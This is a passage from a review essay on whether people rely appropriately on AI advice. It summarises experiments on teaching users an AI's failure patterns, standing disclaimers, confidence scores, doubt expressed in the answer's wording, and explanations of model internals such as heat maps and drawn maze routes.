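Ventura and colleagues were mainly interested in calibration, which they measured as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases she saw. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. On average, the set a person saw explained 31% of the variation in how well calibrated her ratings of individual results were, and the introduction explained another 3%. The researchers conclude that experience of the AI's results matters much more than what people hear beforehand.

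Part of that contrast follows from how they measured calibration. Suppose everyone rates every result at 70, and the AI is right 70% of the time on one set of cases and 90% of the time on another. The ratings are perfectly calibrated for the first set and 20 points off for the second, even though nobody has noticed any difference in the AI's performance. The set of cases explained only 6% of the variation in people's actual ratings, before any comparison with the AI's performance. People probably did notice how well the AI was doing, but less than the 31% suggests.

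The study also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. The researchers couldn't fit a reliable model of changes in calibration, so they tested only whether trust changed. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this decline was no longer statistically reliable once they accounted for the different introductions. Fifteen cases also gave people little time to learn how the AI behaves.

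### Why did the lessons work only sometimes?

Teaching people failure patterns works only if several conditions hold at once, including that the AI's errors cluster and that people act on what they know. The experiments did not all fail on the same condition.

Cabrera and colleagues built clusters into their simulated AI, and Stringham and colleagues found subjects in the exam questions where GPT-3.5-turbo was clearly weak, so a lack of clusters wasn't the problem. The quality of the descriptions doesn't fully explain the results either, because the lessons helped with traffic lights and not with exam questions. Many of the descriptions in Mozannar and colleagues' exam experiment were easy to understand, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience." Those for traffic lights were so vague that they could fit almost any road photograph. One covered city streets and highways in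 typical traffic without severe weather, and another covered city streets and highways with varying weather, traffic and signs.

The most likely reason is that people had a better alternative to the AI's answer on one task but not on the other. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each could make up for the other's mistakes. On exam questions, people alone were 20 points worse than the AI. Learning that the AI is weak on global statistics doesn't help someone who knows even less about them. Mozannar and colleagues also attribute the result to the size of this gap, and add that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations often included statements of uncertainty, which already gave people a hint about when to doubt it. In the traffic-light lessons, the examples may have taught people something that the descriptions did not convey.

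With the satellite images, by contrast, people were already right about 90% of the time without help, and most could see for themselves when the AI had mistaken a glacier for a cloud. The descriptions were true and easy to apply, but they covered errors that people were already catching.

In other cases, participants couldn't tell when the warning applied. The card in the traffic-light experiment listed the AI's lowest accuracy, 62%, for photographs with one to four traffic lights. But participants were trying to find out whether there were any traffic lights, so they couldn't know which photographs this applied to until they had done the task. The limitation in the melanoma study was even harder to use. Participants saw one fixed image of each mole and couldn't rotate or brighten it to see whether the result would change, so they learned that any result might be fragile but had no way to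 tell which ones were.

People can fail to recognize failure patterns even after careful teaching. Mozannar and colleagues mention an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which people looked at examples and described for themselves where the AI was strong or weak. Only half described the groups accurately, and they made significantly better decisions than the rest. They may also have been more careful, so what they learned may not explain the difference. But the finding fits the results for moral scenarios and machine learning, where people had clear descriptions and applied them to the wrong questions.

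The hotel reviews show that people can know about an AI's weakness and still not act on it. Participants working alone were right only 56% of the time, so their own judgement wasn't a good alternative. Reversing the AI's answers where it was weak would have worked better. Each review is either genuine or fake, so reversing the AI's answers on reviews with many exclamation marks, where it was right 20% of the time, gives 80% accuracy. Doing the same on very short reviews, where it was right 40% of the time, gives 60%. Someone who reversed its answers on both groups and followed it everywhere else would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%, but participants given the descriptions scored below the AI's own 73%.

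Cabrera and colleagues suspect that these descriptions weren't actionable enough. Someone told that the AI is "20% accurate" still has to work out what to do, and few people will think of reversing its answer while reading a hotel review. Telling them "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this one, so choose the opposite" might have worked much better.

People may also need time to learn how to use what they know. In an exploratory analysis, participants who had descriptions improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each hotel review and 0.3 with each bird. On the reviews, they started out no better than people who had the AI without descriptions. If people have to use a description repeatedly before it helps, teaching it once beforehand may work less well than showing it repeatedly.

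None of these experiments tested whether the lessons last. People took the test in the same session as the lessons, with the same version of the AI. At work, a user might encounter a particular weakness once a month, long after training and perhaps after the AI has been updated.

The participants were also mostly laypeople, many of them working with an AI that was better at the task than they were. Someone who asks a current language model about an unfamiliar subject is probably like the people answering exam questions. A specialist is more like the people looking at woodpeckers, because she can often handle the difficult cases herself if she doesn't defer to the AI when she is right.

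## Do warnings attached to individual answers work?

Users who are taught an AI system's failure patterns have to remember each pattern and notice when a new case fits it. A warning attached to the answer removes most of that work. Such warnings range from a general "AI can make mistakes" to a score for the answer on the screen. The general warning is nearly always true but doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. A score can help with that, but it does harm when it is wrong.

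### Standing disclaimers

A standing disclaimer is the same sentence under every answer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a well-known disclaimer of this kind in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The warning made no detectable difference to how much the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

That result is fairly typical. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies for possible ways to protect people from false answers by the chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies provide. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general, but particular false statements influenced them as much as before.

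Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps: becoming sceptical of an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. Nearly all the studies looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. So when a warning fails, it is hard to tell why. The user may have ignored it, believed it but had no time to check, or checked and missed the error.

Disclaimers remain popular because they cost almost nothing and perhaps because they seem to offer legal protection, though Blanchard and colleagues doubt they offer much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Companies that post a disclaimer also tend to advertise the same product as reliable, which weakens the warning.

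*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found more favorable results for disclaimers. The researchers recruited 400 online workers to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure that the advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

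One group saw plain advice. A second group also saw a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw an argument for the answer that never stated it, so they had to work it out. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
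|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting words and withholding the answer both helped people reject wrong advice. They also seem to have made people reject more right advice, although this increase could be due to chance. Only people shown the disclaimer both rejected more wrong advice and followed more right advice. People with plain advice were 1.17 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, and with the disclaimer this ratio rose to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

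This is odd, because the disclaimer was identical on every answer and so couldn't have helped anyone see which ones to doubt. It could have worked only by getting people to read the advice more carefully. The result might also be a fluke, since the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks and none of them improved this ratio for the jars. Even on the logic questions, the groups' final accuracy didn't differ significantly. Overall, people got 36% right on their own and 46% with advice, whereas always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 62%.

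On the logic questions, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting advice than after doing so correctly. The disclaimer again did best, as it was the only condition in which people who followed the advice gained significantly less confidence when the advice was wrong.

One problem with highlighting is that a word can be improbable without being false. A model might give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities but give a wrong date a high one. Bo and colleagues point out that users would have to understand this to interpret the colours properly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty at different levels of detail. People who saw it marked on individual tokens (words or pieces of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on whole relations between things. So finer detail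 doesn't necessarily make people more cautious.

### From overall accuracy to accuracy on similar cases

Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, and cite Cabrera and colleagues' experiments as evidence. Those experiments are weaker evidence than Blanchard and colleagues suggest, because the descriptions clearly helped only in the woodpecker task. Behzad and colleagues ran a better test in their income-guessing experiment, giving different groups increasingly specific information about the same AI.

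Their AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups of similar ones through a series of simple splits, such as whether someone is above a certain age. The forest used census data on Californians, such as age, education and working hours, to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers then trained a separate decision tree on the same data to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong. For each of this tree's groups, they could calculate how often the forest had been right.

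This second model was mediocre at detecting the first one's errors. After the researchers balanced its training data between right and wrong predictions, it distinguished them 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If it did equally well on both kinds in normal use, and the forest was wrong on 20% of cases, it would flag about 40% of all predictions, and two-thirds of the flagged ones would be right. The flag is useful only as a reason to check a prediction more closely, because with only two possible answers, switching to the other answer every time would introduce more errors than it fixed.

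The experiment had 272 participants in five groups. Each person did ten practice cases and then 40 cases for a bonus, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and a confidence score | 82.5% |
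| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people recruited separately to work without the AI. They got one or two more answers right out of 40. They also scored slightly above the 80% that someone would have got by always following the AI.

The two groups' scores didn't differ significantly. Behzad and colleagues lean towards accuracy on similar people because the group shown it followed the AI's wrong predictions slightly less often, but this difference wasn't significant either. The experiment was unlikely to show a large difference because the researchers had picked cases where both numbers were above 80% or both were below it, so the two groups got much the same hint.

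Participants also never saw the tree. A message such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%" doesn't show what makes those individuals similar, so nobody could learn a failure pattern and apply it elsewhere. This may be why the groups didn't differ in how well they thought they understood the AI.

### When the score is confidently wrong

Behzad and colleagues deliberately made the cues misleading on four of the AI's eight errors, showing a high confidence score and high accuracy on similar people. On the other four errors, both were low, as they should be. They report how the cues changed the odds of following the AI. For a participant of average age and practice score, their figures work out to roughly these rates.

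| How often people followed the AI | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 93% | 63% | 84% |
| With overall accuracy | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| With confidence score | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| With accuracy on similar people | 97% | 48% | 91% |

Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them follow it slightly more in every column, though only the increase on right predictions was statistically reliable. One would expect this, because the figure is the same for every case and so doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

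The two specific cues changed which predictions people followed. When the AI was wrong and the score was low, people followed it about 12 to 15 percentage points less often than people who saw only the prediction. But when the AI was wrong and the score was high, they followed it 7 to 9 points more often, so high scores led people to miss some errors they would otherwise have caught.

Across all eight errors, the harm and benefit of showing the confidence score nearly cancelled out. People who saw the score accepted about 72% of the errors on average, compared with 73% for people who saw only the prediction. They scored higher on the task almost entirely because they followed the AI more often when it was right. That is a benefit, but a hospital that introduced confidence scores to catch dangerous errors might catch no more of them than before.

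The outcome depends on how many errors get a high score, and the researchers set that share at half. On these rough figures, showing confidence scores would reduce the number of errors people accept only if at least 44% of errors got a low score. A good scoring method might give low scores to a much larger share, but users are least likely to question the errors that still get a high score.

### What do people think a confidence score means?

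Behzad and colleagues' participants got feedback after each of 50 cases, so they could learn how far to trust the scores. Most chatbot users don't get such feedback. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about how they would interpret a chatbot's confidence. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

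These differences affect whether someone asking about a medicine should check the answer. If "85% confident" means an 85% chance of being right, about one such answer in seven is wrong and they should check, but if it means "already verified", they have no reason to.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer, about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources along with wording that suggested high or low confidence. A control group saw only the answer. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

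People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the chatbot appeared confident and 3.62 when it didn't. The gap between right and wrong answers happened to be almost exactly the same, so an arbitrary label influenced people's judgement as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. Even answers with low confidence averaged above the middle of the scale. People were rating a single screenshot, though, and someone about to take the drug might be more careful.

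The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust rose by about half a point on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points when it was wrong. It fell most when the chatbot had been confident in a wrong answer. One of the interviewees had predicted this reaction: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should make chatbots err on the side of low confidence. That would protect trust and might prevent some harm, but people could learn to ignore warnings if too many are needless.

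### Doubt in the answer's own words

A chatbot can also express doubt in the answer itself. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow the search engine's links or search the internet themselves.

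One group saw answers that expressed no doubt. In two other groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose these answers at random, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

People who saw AI answers with no expression of doubt were right 63.9% of the time. Accuracy was 72.8% when the answers expressed doubt in the first person and 67.9% when they expressed it in general terms, which was not a significant improvement. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI was often wrong and nearly all of them searched the internet instead. Only about a fifth of the people who saw AI answers with no doubt did their own search.

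An exploratory analysis shows where the differences came from.

| Share of people's answers that were right | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
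| General group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The random doubt appears to have helped by prompting people to look for evidence elsewhere. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers with doubt and 23% of those without. Some participants also wrote that the system's uncertainty had made them check its links. They could use what they found to tell right answers from wrong ones, which they could not do from the doubt alone.

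The first-person group also did better on wrong answers that expressed no doubt, at 43.6% compared with 33.0% for people who never saw doubt expressed. Seeing doubt expressed on some questions may have made people more careful on the rest. The general group showed no sign of this. People in that group more often blamed the doubt on conflicting information or a hard question, while those in the first-person group more often blamed the AI. That might explain why only the first-person group became warier of the AI as a whole.

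But this AI was wrong half the time, which makes almost any warning look good. In the first-person group, adding doubt to an answer lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects held for a better AI, adding first-person doubt at random would lower people's overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For general doubt, the threshold would be about 57%. These rough estimates come from an exploratory analysis and leave out any wider effect on people's caution. Still, an accurate system probably has to express doubt mainly when it is wrong for the doubt to help.

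Even with the better wording, people accepted many errors. When the AI's answer was wrong but included a statement of uncertainty, about half of the participants' answers were still wrong.

### Does the wording match what the model knows?

A chatbot can express doubt at the right moments only if the model contains some signal of when it is likely to be wrong and its wording conveys that signal. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 301 people questions along with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and did not show to participants.

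They used two measures: the AUROC, here for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin with reality:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |average confidence − actual accuracy|

If people are on average 90% confident in a group of answers but only 60% of those answers are right, that group contributes an error of 30 points, weighted by the number of answers in it.

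The models' internal confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Their ordinary explanations conveyed little of this information to readers, whose AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Readers' calibration error was also much larger, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

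Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People responded to statements such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", so Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's hidden confidence. They did this by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. In those cases, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers.

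On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to choose an answer themselves, but matching the wording didn't make those choices more accurate. They picked the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they picked another one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Like the people in the exam experiments on onboarding, they lacked a better alternative. Saying "I'm not sure" when the AI is likely to be wrong helps people more if they can look up the answer or ask an expert, as Kim and colleagues' participants could.

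*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the chatbots of the time tended not to express doubt by default, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Training may be part of the cause. Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and the study found that the people who supply these preferences are biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

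Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that users who saw the system express doubt in the first person made better decisions but were less willing to use it (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for users who saw no doubt). A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings or repeat visits could easily end up removing the warnings that help people most.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may state their uncertainty better. But accurate internal confidence isn't enough, because the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested already had a useful internal signal and their normal wording didn't convey it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual measures also miss much of the problem, especially with AI agents. An agent repeatedly has to decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check a result or ask for help, and it can be overconfident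 at any of these steps. A single score on its final report wouldn't show a user which step to check.

### Would people keep noticing the warnings?

The experiments with decision tasks were short. Participants typically took under ten minutes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, about 15 in Behzad and colleagues' and about 20 in Kim and colleagues'. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might see the same disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and suspect that their disclaimer would work best on new or occasional users. Their experiment was too short to test this, but the "cry wolf" effect in older research on alarms makes it plausible.

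Specific warnings could have this problem too, and it gets worse as systems improve. Suppose a warning appears on 80% of a system's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the system gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, users will see 240 warnings, two-thirds of them on wrong answers. If a better system gets only 20 wrong, users will see 114 warnings, 98 of them on right answers. A user who checks every warning will then find an error only about one time in seven, even though warnings still appear on the same percentages of wrong and right answers.

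Whether that is worth her time depends on how much harm an error would do. Checking seven drug doses to catch one dangerous mistake is worthwhile, but few people would check seven film recommendations to avoid one bad evening. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording of disclaimers or showing them only where errors are especially common. Developers could also set a different threshold for each kind of question, so that a chatbot would warn about a dose if there were even a small chance of error, but hardly ever about a film.

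## Do explanations of a model's workings do better?

A warning gives a user a reason to doubt an answer, but she still has to find out whether the answer is wrong. An explanation of the model's internals is supposed to help by showing her what the answer is based on, so that she can reject it if the basis looks unsound. In most experiments, though, people who saw such explanations became no better at catching the model's errors, and in some they became worse. The clearest exceptions are explanations that let people check the answer itself, and those may reveal very little about how the model works.

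### Reading the whole model

The simplest test uses a model that people can read in full, so a misleading explanation can't account for the result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. In one version, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000. Some participants saw these numbers, and others saw only the predicted price. Another version used eight features instead of two but gave almost the same predictions.

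The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of five groups, one of which had no model. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better than the others at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because its predictions were better than theirs.

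The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

This is evidence against the argument that someone who understands how a system works can foresee where it will fail. These participants understood the process well enough to predict its output, but they didn't consider when that output would be absurd, at least while they were also trying to price an apartment.

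A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight numbers in the longer formula made larger errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups with a model. In a third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they heard about any model. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's errors. The researchers suspect that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment, and that people who have already looked closely at the apartment are more likely to have noticed its odd layout.

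All these findings come from laypeople who priced a dozen or so apartments. An estate agent who used the same formula every day might learn to distrust it for apartments with unusually many bathrooms.

### Explanations on top of a confidence score

Many earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores. In one of the studies, people working alone told fake hotel reviews from real ones 51% of the time. They reached 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%.

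Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as people working alone. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each group had roughly 100 participants. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer, as estimated by LIME.

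On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answers and confidence scores, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI did alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

The explanations changed people's decisions in ways these averages don't show. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an argument for the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors there were easy to spot, which may have made people more cautious.

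To test whether better explanations would help more, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand, but accuracy didn't significantly improve. On beer reviews, though, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

Highlighted words could add little in this comparison because the AI's confidence scores were already unusually informative. In each set of reviews, the AI made seven of its eight errors on the 25 reviews where it was least confident. It was therefore wrong on 28% of the less confident half and only 4% of the more confident half.

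The experiment also can't show which kind of explanation would do better alone, because the highlighted words always appeared with the confidence score. It shows only that adding an explanation of internals to a warning about the single case made no measurable difference. The logic questions don't test explanations of internals, because people wrote the arguments, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

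Specialists show a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scans a third time.

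*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions didn't improve it further. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Averages over so many different tasks could easily hide a few where explanations work well.

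### Would a doctor notice that a model is looking at bones?

An explanation ought to be most useful when it shows that a model is plainly relying on the wrong thing, which highlighted words in a beer review seldom do. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested that situation with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

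Each clinician first judged two patients without an AI and then six with one. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions. When the model was biased, these could show it relying on bone density, a sign of age, even though pneumonia is a lung disease.

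Without an AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each model.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by about 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, and even the largest gain in that range would have left them less accurate than they were without any AI.

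A clinician benefits from a map that highlights the bones only if she notices that the colour is in the wrong place, guesses that the model is picking up the patient's age, and discounts the prediction. As with the inked moles, a written warning would spare her these steps once somebody had found the bias. No group in the study received such a warning, so nobody knows how much of the lost accuracy it would have restored.

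### Teaching people to work with a model's internals

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Perhaps, then, people would benefit more from explanations of a model's internals if they first learned how models work.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without technical training run two experiments that researchers use on language models. One shows what the model would predict if processing stopped at each layer. The other copies an activation, a set of numbers computed inside the model, from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In the tool's main example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If the user drags in an activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris".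 This shows that the copied numbers carried information that the answer depended on.

The researchers randomly assigned people with no formal AI background to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to the parts of a language model. In the final sample of 61, the PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers on a 13-question test, and the other group averaged 8.66. The difference is inconclusive, with a plausible range from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more. Nobody took the test beforehand and there was no group without a tool, so the study can't show that either tool taught people anything.

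PatchLens did get people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also found the session slightly less demanding. But they answered fewer questions correctly than the other group, even though they rated their own understanding higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30.

The learning goal of distinguishing a confident model from a correct one was about the closest thing in the test to a limitation explanation. It was among the three goals on which PatchLens users scored lowest and overrated themselves most. The result is only descriptive and comes from a small group, but it suggests that working with a model's internals doesn't automatically teach people to doubt fluent answers.

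Both tools teach people about a model's internals, so comparing them doesn't show whether explaining where a model fails works better than explaining how it works. The comparison also didn't measure reliance. Someone who has turned "Rome" into "Paris" has learned something true about the model, but still can't tell which of a chatbot's statements about Rome are false.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

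People accept wrong answers even when they are given an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this is often a sensible way to save effort rather than a result of laziness or bias. Accepting an answer takes no effort, while checking it takes time and thought. If reading the explanation is about as much work as doing the task, many people won't read it.

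A simplified version of their account is that people check an answer when

p × b > c

Here p is the chance that the AI is wrong, b is what the person gains by catching an error, and c is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check always finds the error and lets her correct it.)

Suppose catching an error is worth 50 cents to a user, and checking an answer takes 15 cents' worth of effort. If she thinks the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth only 10 cents to her on average, so she accepts the answer without checking. A good explanation might reduce the effort to 5 cents' worth, making the check worthwhile. A warning could also make the check worthwhile, without making it any easier. If she learned that the AI is wrong 48% of the time on this group of cases, a check would be worth 24 cents, more than the 15 cents of effort.

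An explanation of a system's limitations can help a user decide when to check its output, and some other explanations make checking easier. A user who had both could check quickly where errors are common and check less elsewhere.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants worked out which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

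The first study had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers, since solving the maze was about as quick as checking the route. In 50-by-50 mazes, which were hard to solve, the drawn route reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes too, but it had no clear effect there.

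Another group got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". These people accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn on the maze, and the list seemed no better than no explanation. The list and the drawing contained the same information, so format alone can change the result of a comparison between explanations.

The stakes also mattered. In a study, 114 people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

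The most striking result comes from an exploratory study in which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, however, and each person saw only three wrong answers. The blue line also almost tells people that the AI has failed, so it is more like a warning about a single case than an explanation of how the AI works. A program that can detect an illegal move could reject the route and look for another. Still, people didn't accept errors they could plainly see, so overreliance isn't inevitable.

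### Does the explanation have to describe the model?

The researchers simulated the AI and generated its routes themselves, so the routes didn't come from inside a model. A drawn route helps because it is evidence about the exit, and it would help just as much if the AI had found the exit another way.

Fok and Weld's (2023) central argument in *In Search of Verifiability* is that explanations can help a person and an AI together outperform either one working alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare this with mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning.

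In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, the team of person and AI did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three it did better, but it did just as well when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. In the remaining five results, people could verify the answer, and the team beat both of its members. One of these five is from the maze experiment, and others involve questions for which the AI supplies supporting text.

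This split may be too clean. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they could easily have classified a borderline case the other way. The table also can't fully separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task, because an explanation can only prove an answer if the answer can be proved on the spot.

Many important decisions can't be checked when they are made. For example, no explanation can let a judge verify that a defendant won't commit another crime next year. Fok and Weld accept that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Failure patterns have an advantage here because developers can find them by counting errors once the outcomes are known. A court could learn that a system has often been wrong about a certain group of defendants, although the judge would still need a better way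 to decide those cases.

When people can't verify an answer, it matters again whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a bank whose explanation cites a customer's stable employment, although the model never used it. They warn that a plausible explanation like this can lead people to follow bad advice because it fits what they already believe. People who can check the answer directly have some protection against this.

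Even a faithful explanation can fail to help people catch a model's errors. The apartment formula was faithful, since it was the model itself, but it made people worse at correcting a large error. Fok and Weld suggest that, at best, an explanation of a model's internals reveals an obvious mismatch between what the model did and what it should have done, so people know to disregard its answer. The heat maps over patients' bones showed clinicians such a mismatch, with little or no benefit.

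### Comparing the two kinds directly

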